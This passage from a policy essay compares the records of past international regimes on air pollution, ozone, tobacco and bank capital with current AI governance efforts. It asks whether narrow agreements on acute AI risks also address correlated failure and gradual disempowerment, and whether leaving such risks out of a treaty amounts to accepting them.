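Other researchers have reached different conclusions from similar data. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, estimated that the 1985 protocol reduced sulphur emissions by about 3 per cent a year. According to Isaksen, the version they published in 2011 found no significant effect, mainly because it allowed each country its own long-term trend. If a country's emissions are flat until it joins and then fall steadily, a trend line drawn through all the years slopes downwards, and the calculation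 treats part of the treaty's effect as a decline that would have happened anyway. Isaksen also cites work by Finus and Tjøtta on the 1994 sulphur protocol, the first that negotiators based on critical loads. Its targets were very close to what a model predicted governments would do out of self-interest, so better science does not seem to have persuaded them to make larger sacrifices.

The results for nitrogen oxides and volatile compounds are harder to dismiss, because Isaksen measures effects from about a year before those protocols and the gap keeps growing for a decade. The air-pollution treaties probably reduced emissions, perhaps to a tenth to a fifth below what they would otherwise have been. That reduction is worthwhile, though far smaller than the total fall in sulphur emissions.

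The regime has had more trouble with ammonia, which comes largely from farms. Governments are now revising the main protocol and want to halve the damage to health and ecosystems between 2015 and 2040. *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, from the Swedish environmental group AirClim, reports that at their December 2025 meeting the United Kingdom argued for making the technical rules for agriculture voluntary guidance, while other delegations wanted to keep them as a formal annex. AirClim does not expect an agreement before the end of 2027.

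### Ozone and climate

The ozone regime moved faster. The Vienna Convention contained no limits, but two years later the Montreal Protocol listed the chemicals that governments had to control, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. It defined each country's consumption of a chemical as

$$C = P + I - E$$

where $P$ is production, $I$ imports and $E$ exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30 had consumed 90. Officials could work this out from factory accounts and customs records without counting a single refrigerator. Only 46 countries ratified at first, but they included all the major producers, among them the United States, France, Germany and Japan, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

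Mostafa Tolba, the UN environment chief who helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement. The New Indian Express opinion article *Climate action whose time is here* (2026) recalls his phrase and explains how the approach worked. Governments began with limited cuts and tightened them as they gained experience. Expert panels assessed the damage and the possible substitutes, and binding schedules gave companies the confidence to invest in replacements. Poorer countries received more time to comply, and money from a shared fund. If current policies hold, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 across most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

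Some of the decline in CFCs would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. The United States had banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and the companies that made CFCs could hope to sell the replacements. Nearly every country eventually joined the treaty, so for the later years there are too few non-members to build a good synthetic control. But earlier national bans can't easily explain why countries that had shown little interest in the problem also gave up almost all the listed chemicals on the treaty's schedules. The case that the treaty changed the outcome is stronger here than for the other four regimes.

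The Montreal Protocol also led manufacturers to replace CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but can trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. According to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs under the protocol in 2009, governments adopted the amendment in 2016, and it came into force in 2019. India, one of the world's largest markets, must make its first cut, of 10 per cent, in 2032. That is 23 years after the proposal, even though the regime was successful and its institutions were already in place.

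The climate treaties also started with a framework convention and added specific commitments later, but with much weaker results. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited only richer countries' emissions, and the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Nearly every country joined the 1992 convention, yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then.

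That rise doesn't prove the treaties had no effect. But researchers can't construct a synthetic control for the Paris Agreement, because almost no large economy stayed outside it when it began. They have to compare actual emissions with a forecast that depends on assumptions about how quickly solar panels and batteries would have become cheaper without the agreement.

Governments had less to give up when they controlled CFCs than when they tried to limit carbon dioxide. Refrigerators could work with other coolants, and only a few chemical companies had to retool. But almost every factory, farm and household used fossil fuels, and in 1992 the alternatives were expensive.

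Broad membership has also made climate decisions slow. UN climate conferences need consensus, and COP31 ended on 22 November 2026 without agreement on its main text after the European Union and the United Kingdom opposed a draft that did not mention fossil fuels (PortNews, *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks*, 2026). The International Maritime Organization can adopt shipping rules by a two-thirds vote, but its members still postponed a 2025 decision on emissions to 2026. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 (*How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*).

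### Tobacco

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention is strong evidence that governments will negotiate over domestic policy. It deals mainly with domestic measures such as smoke-free buildings, health warnings on packets and limits on sales to children. It has 181 parties, according to *Impact assessment of the WHO FCTC over its first decade*. The parties report steady progress in adopting these measures, and the share of the world's people who smoke has fallen.

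It is less clear how much of this the convention caused. Smoking bans work where governments enforce them, but governments might have introduced them without a treaty. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compares cigarette consumption after the convention's adoption in 2003 with the level that earlier trends predicted. Global consumption was already declining, and the analysis found no significant change in the rate of decline.

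Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the ten years after each country ratified with the trend before, in 170 countries excluding China. They looked at smokers under 25, the age by which most smokers have started, and at how many people aged 45 to 59 quit.

Both results could be correct. If a treaty stops teenagers from taking up smoking, total cigarette sales may hardly change for years, because older smokers buy most of the cigarettes. The two results also use different starting dates. A government that ratifies has often just decided to act against smoking, so the fall in smoking after ratification may partly reflect that decision. Because almost every country joined, neither approach has a large group of non-members for comparison.

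Poor data made the question harder to answer. Fifteen years after the convention's adoption, researchers still lacked suitable public figures on cigarette consumption. *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* explains that companies held some of the data privately and that the rest was scattered across national statistical offices. Tobacco researchers had to assemble their figures after the convention was adopted, whereas European governments had set up and paid for joint pollution monitoring before they agreed on limits.

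The convention has helped governments in a way that consumption figures don't measure. When the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's packaging rules before an international tribunal, Uruguay could answer that it was carrying out a treaty. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* considers the convention paramount in that defence. The article also warns that treaty negotiations are expensive, may fail, and bring benefits only in the relatively distant future.

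### Bank capital

The Basel standards deal with financial fragility, which makes them the closest precedent for correlated failure. Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on them in the Basel Committee, and each then writes them into its own rules. No treaty obliges them to. The most important standard concerns a ratio:

$$\text{capital ratio} = \frac{\text{common equity}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}$$

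Common equity is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under Basel III, the Basel accord that followed the 2008 financial crisis, a bank must hold common equity equal to at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets and should normally hold another 2.5 per cent as a buffer. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets should therefore have €7 billion of common equity, and would still have €2 billion after losing €5 billion.

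The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* reports that banks have become more resilient and attributes part of the improvement to the reforms. To separate the reforms' effect from the general recovery, the committee compared banks by how strong they were just before the reforms. The banks most affected by the new rules improved their ratios the most, by adding capital rather than shrinking (finews.asia, *Basel III Turns Banks into Bastions of Stability*). The committee also found that market measures of systemic risk had improved, with no considerable harm to lending (Basel Committee, 2022).

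This evidence is reasonable but weaker than it looks. After a crisis, investors and depositors avoid banks with little capital, so the weakest banks had the most reason to improve even without new rules. The committee was also evaluating its own work. It concedes that the pandemic was an inconclusive test because governments were also supporting the economy. Advisor.ca reports that after several banks failed in 2023, the committee concluded that Basel III had helped prevent a worse crisis and that the rules do not aim for "zero failures".

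International banking standards work without a treaty largely because supervisors have their own reasons to follow them. A finance ministry wants its banks to survive, and foreign supervisors may restrict banks from countries with weak rules. But common rules can make banks more alike. If a rule treats one kind of asset as safe, every bank has a reason to buy it, and they all lose money together if the rule is wrong. An international list of approved AI models could have the same effect by encouraging every hospital and bank to use the same few.

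### The conditions for success and the two AI risks

The ozone regime dealt with a harm that governments could count, and there were few producers and affordable substitutes. The air-pollution and Basel regimes show that shared measurement and national self-interest also help. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, an article about the recruitment of doctors and nurses from poorer countries, includes a similar list that Hoffman and Røttingen drew up in 2015 for treaties with social aims. According to the list, governments need incentives that match their own interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise departures, and organised groups with the money to press for action. The voluntary code on recruitment seems to have lacked these. Four years after its adoption, most interviewees in four rich countries said it had caused no significant change in policy.

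Five regimes are too few to establish a rule, and some conditions were met only after negotiations had begun. In 1967 nobody could say how much Swedish acid rain came from Britain. In 1987 some replacements for CFCs were not ready, and companies developed them partly because of the treaty's schedules. A risk that does not meet a condition today may meet it later, partly because governments have started to negotiate.

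Correlated failure meets most of the conditions at least in part. Financial supervisors can already measure much of the risk. Only a few companies produce the leading models, so an agreement among their home governments could cover much of the market, as the Montreal Protocol did with 46 members. But this concentration is also a large part of the danger. Models that anyone can download are also harder to control than chemicals made in factories.

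A more serious difficulty is that a bank can usually find a substitute for its model, but the substitute may make the same mistakes. Companies could then comply with a rule against relying on one supplier by switching to a product with a hidden fault of its own, as they did with HFCs.

Basel III offers a partial model for regulating AI suppliers. It requires extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, so supervisors already accept that a firm's obligations should depend on its importance to others. They could likewise require more testing from an AI supplier as more critical services came to rely on it. Supervisors would still have to develop a way to measure the risk of similar mistakes, because the Basel rules measure size and connections instead.

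Gradual disempowerment meets far fewer of the conditions. Human influence has no unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of sulphur. Few companies make the models, but a very large number of offices and firms decide how to use them, which makes the problem more like ammonia from farms than CFCs from chemical plants. Substitutes helped governments phase out CFCs, because industry could switch to other chemicals that did the same job. In gradual disempowerment, AI is itself the substitute, so governments that wanted to preserve human influence would have to keep people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply, and the cost of doing so would rise as AI improved.

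In the review by Hoffman and colleagues, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they break them. It is hard to know whether the convention made anything worse, since nearly every country has joined it. Still, a government that planned to automate its police and courts could gain the same credit by signing a promise to protect human influence.

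The tobacco convention is the most encouraging precedent, because it led governments to make commitments about their own citizens. But doctors could count deaths from smoking, and hardly any government argued that efficiency justified lung cancer. A treaty on human influence would start without that agreement. It could still help some governments defend their laws against lawsuits, as the tobacco convention helped Uruguay. If a country required human judges in its courts and a foreign AI company sued over the lost business, the country could cite the treaty in its defence. That would help only governments that already wanted to keep people in charge.

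## Why negotiators narrow AI agreements to acute risks

Governments that want to keep people in charge would still have to persuade others to put that aim into an agreement. Since 2024, diplomats, campaigners and regulators have drawn up several lists of AI dangers, and the lists tend to be shorter when the wording is closer to a commitment. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems usually remain, while unemployment, discrimination and the concentration of power are usually dropped or made optional.

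### The case for a short list

The people who can conclude an AI agreement have very little time for it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked for about an hour when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi also raised trade, Taiwan, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud. Officials work out the details beforehand, but they too must choose what to put before their leaders. Sceptics of using agreements to address diffuse risks would give the time to dangers that allow no second chance, such as an engineered pandemic.

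Reluctant states also limit what an agreement can contain. Suppose five states would accept 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 inspections a year at their data centres. If all five have to accept the same number, the agreement can require only one each, or five in total. Without the most reluctant state, it can require five each, or 20 in total, but that state may have most of the data centres. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up its AI work to China. An agreement without the United States would leave out many of the most important AI companies.

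Each subject added to a treaty gives a reluctant state another reason to refuse. If the state has an 80 per cent chance of accepting any one subject, and its views on different subjects are independent, its chance of accepting a treaty on six subjects is only $0.8^6$, or about 26 per cent.

However, adding subjects to a negotiation can also make a deal possible. Suppose a rule on testing AI models would benefit state A by 5 points and harm state B by 2, while a tariff cut would benefit B by 5 and harm A by 2. Each state would refuse the measure that harms it if that measure were offered alone, but both would gain 3 points from a package of the two. American and Chinese officials had an opportunity for this kind of package deal because they held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Yet the trade board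 that the two governments set up deals with "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that this leaves AI, chips and Taiwan "outside the room".

The argument from enforcement is harder to answer. Writers such as Chayes and Chayes hold that states generally keep their agreements. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states often comply because treaties ask little of them. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a country was already going to cut its emissions by 20 per cent, a promise to do so has no depth, even if the country complies perfectly. Deeper agreements give states more to gain from cheating, so they need stronger enforcement.

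This argument is about depth, but it also suggests why breadth can be costly when inspectors are scarce. A state that considers only its own costs will keep a promise if

$$pF \geq c$$

where $p$ is the probability that others detect a breach, $F$ is the penalty and $c$ is the cost of keeping the promise. Suppose the penalty is 20. If inspectors concentrate on one promise and detect 90 per cent of breaches, they can enforce a promise that costs up to 18. If they divide their effort among six promises and detect 15 per cent of breaches of each, they can enforce only promises that cost up to 3. A state that would lose 10 by giving up a dangerous training run would therefore obey the narrow treaty and break the broad one.

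The example assumes that the same inspectors check everything. In practice, bank supervisors can compare registers of AI suppliers without taking engineers away from data centres. Governments could therefore add a clause on correlated failure in finance without weakening enforcement of a limit on training. A clause on how ministries use AI would need more people, but they would be interviewers and auditors rather than chip specialists.

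A narrow treaty can also require little change from the governments that sign it. Governments that don't intend to let AI launch their nuclear weapons give up nothing by promising not to. Such a promise may still reassure a rival, which is a good reason to make it, but sceptics can't assume that a narrower treaty will require governments to change more.

### From mass unemployment to six red lines

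In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warned of a wide range of risks: engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation, threats to security, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. It urged governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026.

The Athens Roundtable was one of six workshops held in five countries. The organisers say six subjects came up at every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Mass unemployment is not on that list, nor is it among the organisers' examples of possible prohibitions.

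Disinformation is still covered, but much more narrowly. One example is a ban on deploying AI systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations simultaneously. A regulator could test a model against expert persuaders and look for a coordinated campaign. The ban would not cover millions of mediocre articles from thousands of unconnected websites, although together they might do more to make people distrust what they read.

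The organisers call red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, since even rivals want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. That is a sensible way to choose the subject of a first agreement. It also explains why unemployment is left out, because a government has no similar interest in limiting automation if it hopes to profit from it.

The organisers say that the six subjects "surfaced independently" at each workshop and that this shows potential convergence on what is unacceptable. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the same campaign convened the workshops and participants came to discuss prohibitions, so they naturally named things that governments can prohibit. The workshops show which risks are easy to agree on and suit a prohibition, but they can't show that these risks matter most, because participants could have left out more serious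 risks that are hard to prohibit.

A sceptic can accept this explanation and still want a narrow treaty, because states can only sign what they agree on. But the explanation does show that risks aren't necessarily less serious just because experts and diplomats keep leaving them out.

Negotiators addressing acute risks can also build on the work of existing institutions. The organisers want specialists and diplomats to draft red lines in their own fields, and note that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways AI could help people misuse chemicals in a March 2026 report. AI companies have also published safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and negotiators could harmonise these thresholds. Negotiators seeking an agreement on human influence over institutions would have no established international body or company thresholds to start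 from.

One of the campaign's examples shows that a list of red lines can include slow harms. For AI systems aimed at children, the organisers propose assessments before deployment and continuous monitoring afterwards, because harms to children "are cumulative and may not be immediately visible". The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that takes over decisions in a benefits office. Children's safety is easier to agree on, since hardly any government would defend harming children, but the organisers have already accepted that a duty to monitor can accompany a prohibition.

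### What happened to discrimination in the EU code

The drafts of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* show a similar selection. The code is voluntary and helps companies demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, so it does not bind states. But its drafters had to decide which risks every developer of the most advanced models must assess, and treaty negotiators would face the same choice.

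The first draft, published in November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, published in March 2025, required companies to assess only four in every case: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It listed discrimination among further risks for companies to consider. The final text of July 2025 also required companies to assess those four, and it treated AI systems that create or improve other AI models as a possible source of loss of control.

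The final code also requires companies to follow a structured process to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Its examples include discrimination, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. A company may conclude that none of these is a systemic risk for its model, but it must assess the risk of cyberattacks in every case.

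The drafters had a legal reason to treat discrimination differently. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a simple program that ranks job applicants can discriminate without any such capabilities. The EU also has separate laws against discrimination, so leaving it out of the document does less harm. The same argument would not justify leaving out gradual disempowerment, because no comparable body of law protects people's influence over institutions as AI replaces their work.

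The code also has each developer assess its own model, so correlated failures can go unnoticed, as they can when a supervisor examines each bank separately. Even a conscientious developer could not estimate the risk of such failures without data from its competitors and their customers.

### A broad statement and a narrow call in Paris

France has hosted both a broad AI declaration and a narrow one. Europe 1's *61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA «ouverte»* reports that 61 countries, including China and India, supported a statement on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. They called for governments to avoid market concentration and make AI sustainable for people and the planet. The summit also launched an observatory of AI's energy use, run by the International Energy Agency.

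The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit statement. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back. A narrower list of risks could have satisfied only the British objection, because Britain wanted a more definite text while the United States distrusted regulation in general.

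On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of about 50 participants that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises the French presidency's communiqué. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and to loss of control. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, collect them in a public repository and improve early warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to disclose known risks, keep a way to interrupt their models and let independent experts examine them.

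ABC Color's detailed summary does not mention market concentration or energy use, two concerns of the 2025 summit. Two of the promises could still help with diffuse risks. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks, which an engineer might use after finding that 40 hospitals relied on the same faulty model. Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. That could help when many systems fail together and the supplier can be traced, but people who gradually lost influence through thousands of separate automation decisions would have no specific party to sue.

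The narrower text did not attract more states. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with companies and civil society organisations. Leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but their countries are not on the list. According to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, five of the six states that signed had also supported the broad statement in 2025, as had Japan. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2025 summit was much larger and the Paris call remains open to new signatures.

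The call's promises are more specific than a wish for inclusive AI, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI have also made them. But the communiqué gives no timetable and no sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The narrower subject therefore produced clearer promises, but not the enforcement that is supposed to make narrow agreements credible.

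Britain now wants to lead the next attempt. At the November meeting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to the UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Weeks later he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, described in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The remaining guardrail is that the public can be confident AI is a force for good, which is no clearer than the statement Britain rejected in 2025.

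Burnham's central principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The danger he described was AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, and his principle can be met while gradual disempowerment continues. A tax office would satisfy it as long as someone could turn off the office's software, even if no official there still knew how to assess a tax return.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

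In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same purpose, although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. This wording is broad enough to let officials discuss lost jobs or banks' dependence on a few models.

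The expected agenda for November was narrower. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed attacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons and AI agents that escape control as shared concerns. It listed military use and mass surveillance as possible sources of conflict. Surveillance can be a diffuse risk because it may weaken people's power over their government without any single disaster. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

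The governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the definition would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

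Whether the channel covers correlated failures could depend on that definition. Suppose trading systems in New York and Shanghai use versions of the same freely available model and all start selling on the same morning. Each government might suspect the other of an attack. Officials could compare records and find the common fault if the channel covers market crashes, but might have no agreed way to do so if it covers only theft and intrusion. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche made a similar case for using the channel when AI agents break into sensitive infrastructure and neither government can easily prove that it did not order the attack.

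An incident channel would do much less about gradual disempowerment. If a ministry replaces its analysts with AI over ten years, there may never be a single event that would prompt anyone to use the channel. The dialogue suits this subject better, because officials can discuss a trend without first agreeing that something has gone wrong.

At the Shenzhen meeting in November, the two leaders went a little further on military AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. In the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi called more generally for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

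This is the sort of narrow subject that sceptics recommend, but nobody can yet check whether the promise is being kept. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments would first have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough. They would then have to distinguish real human judgement from rubber-stamping, a difficulty raised at the Athens Roundtable.

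Military AI also poses a diffuse risk. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An army could come to depend on AI one decision at a time, without ever formally giving it the authority to attack. Arms control negotiators who want to keep people in charge of weapons therefore already have to deal with part of gradual disempowerment.

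Neither government seems close to a binding treaty on any of these subjects. VOA reports that Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation". But he also said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi would work on reasonable AI rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

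This weakens the case for keeping the dialogue narrow. Officials who are only exchanging views have no demanding promises to enforce, so the strongest argument against breadth, that states can't enforce many such promises at once, doesn't apply. Discussing shared AI suppliers would take meeting time but no inspectors, and it might build trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two governments might start with something "relatively easy", meaning farm trade as opposed to AI. Within AI, comparing how supervisors test banks for shared faults could be easier than discussing military systems, since neither government wants its banks to fail.

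### Whether a halt would also reduce diffuse risks

Some narrow treaties might reduce diffuse risks without mentioning them. The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and three colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training, prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence and track AI chips to verify compliance. They mainly aim to prevent human extinction, but they say the agreement would also help against mass unemployment.

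Proponents of a halt have a good argument. If nobody can train a more capable model, firms can't use one to replace their staff. A halt would also weaken competitive pressure between states, because a country that limits automation has less to fear from rivals whose AI stays at about today's level.

The authors would, however, let people keep using current AI systems that are safe. As an invented example, suppose an economy has 100 kinds of office work. AI can do 30 of them, but firms use it for only 10. After ten years without a halt, AI can do 80 kinds of work and firms use it for 60. With a halt, AI can still do only 30, but firms use it for all of them by then. Firms use AI for half as many kinds of work as they would have without the halt, but three times as many as when the halt began.

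Those extra 20 kinds of work might include some that greatly affect people's influence, such as summarising complaints for a minister or deciding which cases an official reads. Organisations often take years to change their procedures around a new tool, so dependence can keep growing long after the tool stops improving. The halt would give governments time to measure this dependence and decide what to protect. If they didn't use that time, fewer people would remember how to do the work when the next generation of models arrived.

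A limit on training could raise or lower the risk of correlated failure. It would prevent new companies from building large models, so banks and hospitals might all end up using the same few permitted systems. But Kim's and Goel's groups found in tests that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, so a halt might also prevent models from becoming even more alike. Regulators would still need registers of which services share a supplier, which a limit on training doesn't provide.

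*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would allow development to continue unless auditors found a serious danger. Training above a set amount of computing power would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

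Such a treaty would slow automation only when an audit led to a pause. A model that refused to help terrorists, obeyed its operators and shut down on command would probably pass. It might also be reliable enough for a finance ministry to dismiss most of its analysts, and auditors who examine one model at a time would have no reason to stop this. The definition of unacceptable risk could include effects on employment and institutions, but then the treaty would no longer be narrow, and its members would have to settle the disputes about values that narrowing was meant to avoid.

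A halt would do more than the conditional treaty against diffuse risks because it would demand much more of states. Although its subject is narrow, it would require the United States and China to give up an advantage that both are competing for, and Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Governments do seem ready to make narrow promises, such as testing whether models can help people make biological weapons or keeping officers involved in major military strikes, but these would not stop a benefits office from automating as quickly as before.

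## Whether leaving a risk out signals acceptance

If a benefits office automates just as quickly under a narrow AI treaty as it would have without one, the treaty has neither helped nor done harm. People who say silence signals acceptance are making a stronger claim, that leaving a risk out makes it worse. Courts might read the omission as permission. Governments and companies might point to the signed text as proof they have dealt with AI. Or limits on one activity might push money and effort into another that the treaty doesn't restrict.

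### Silence and permission in international law

In 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people aboard the Turkish ship. Turkey put a French officer on trial, and France objected that Turkey had no right to do so. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey could hold the trial because no rule of international law prohibited it. Lawyers use the name "Lotus principle" for the idea that states may do whatever international law does not forbid.

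The principle is weaker support than it seems for the fear that leaving a risk out of a treaty signals acceptance. If no rule now stops a government from automating its tax office, the government is already free to do so, and a biological weapons treaty that doesn't mention tax offices doesn't change that.

Some lawyers also doubt that "not prohibited" means "permitted". In 2010 the International Court of Justice, the successor to the court in the Lotus case, advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law, because no rule prohibited it. *Declaration of Judge Simma* (Simma, 2010), written by one of the court's judges, agreed with the result but called the reasoning an "old, tired view of international law". Simma argued that the law can be deliberately silent, and that an act it does not prohibit may be anything from merely tolerated to desirable. *Does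 Kosovo Lie in the Lotus-Land of Freedom?* (Peters, 2011) also accepted the result but questioned the court's method. On Simma's view, an AI treaty's silence about automation would show only that states had not regulated it. But the court had just taken the approach he was criticising, so a government could still rely on the Lotus principle.

A list creates a different difficulty, because lawyers sometimes infer that drafters meant to exclude whatever they left out. *A Contrario Interpretation in the Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice* (2017), by Yusuf, then the court's vice-president, and Peat, examines how that court and its predecessor have used this inference. In 1931 it supported Lithuania against those who wanted it to reopen a disused railway. Lithuania's promise of free traffic on the river to the port of Memel did not mention railways, and the judges took this as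 a sign that it had kept its right to restrict them.

The International Court of Justice rejected this inference in a 2016 case. Colombia had given a year's notice that it was leaving a treaty on settling disputes, and Nicaragua sued it one day before the notice ran out. The treaty protected cases begun before a state gave notice, so Colombia argued that cases begun afterwards were unprotected. The court replied that such an inference is justified only if it fits the text, context and purpose of the whole treaty. Colombia's reading would have disabled the treaty's procedures for a year while the treaty was still in force. Yusuf and Peat conclude that the inference has never decided a case by itself.

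For AI, whether an omission implies permission would depend largely on how similar the omitted uses were to the listed ones. If a treaty prohibited self-copying AI systems and AI help with biological weapons, nobody could plausibly infer that its drafters had approved of automated benefits offices, which have nothing to do with its purpose. The sample clause that requires officials to examine asylum, welfare and sentencing decisions is riskier. A government that automated its tax appeals could argue that the drafters had considered which official decisions needed a human and had left tax out. An omission is therefore most likely to imply permission in a treaty that covers part of a diffuse risk, and unlikely to in one that covers only acute risks.

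### The climate opinion of July 2025

The strongest evidence against reading silence as permission comes from climate law. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change. Some governments argued that only the climate treaties applied, because they contained carefully balanced compromises that older, more general duties could not override. These governments relied on *lex specialis*, the maxim that a specific rule sometimes prevails over a general one.

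The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It held that a specific treaty displaces a general rule only if the two actually conflict or the parties meant one to exclude the other. The judges found neither a conflict nor such an intention. They noted that the preambles of the 1992 climate convention and the Paris Agreement refer to other rules and principles, and that governments knew about those rules when they negotiated and could have written down any intention to displace them.

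States therefore still have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment under customary law, which arises from states' general practice and not from a treaty. The International Court of Justice found that a state that fully keeps its treaty promises probably meets most of that duty, but that the treaty and the customary duty remain independent. The judges noted that the climate treaties don't address whether states need further treaties, but did not conclude that states could stop making them. They used the customary duties as the standard for deciding whether existing agreements still serve their purpose.

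The International Court of Justice acknowledged that the risks from emissions can be hard to assess because emissions are cumulative and diffuse, but it still expected states to assess the most significant individual projects. It also allowed them to use general procedures that cover many activities at once. A government could assess automation in the same two ways, with a general review of its ministries and a separate review for a very large system.

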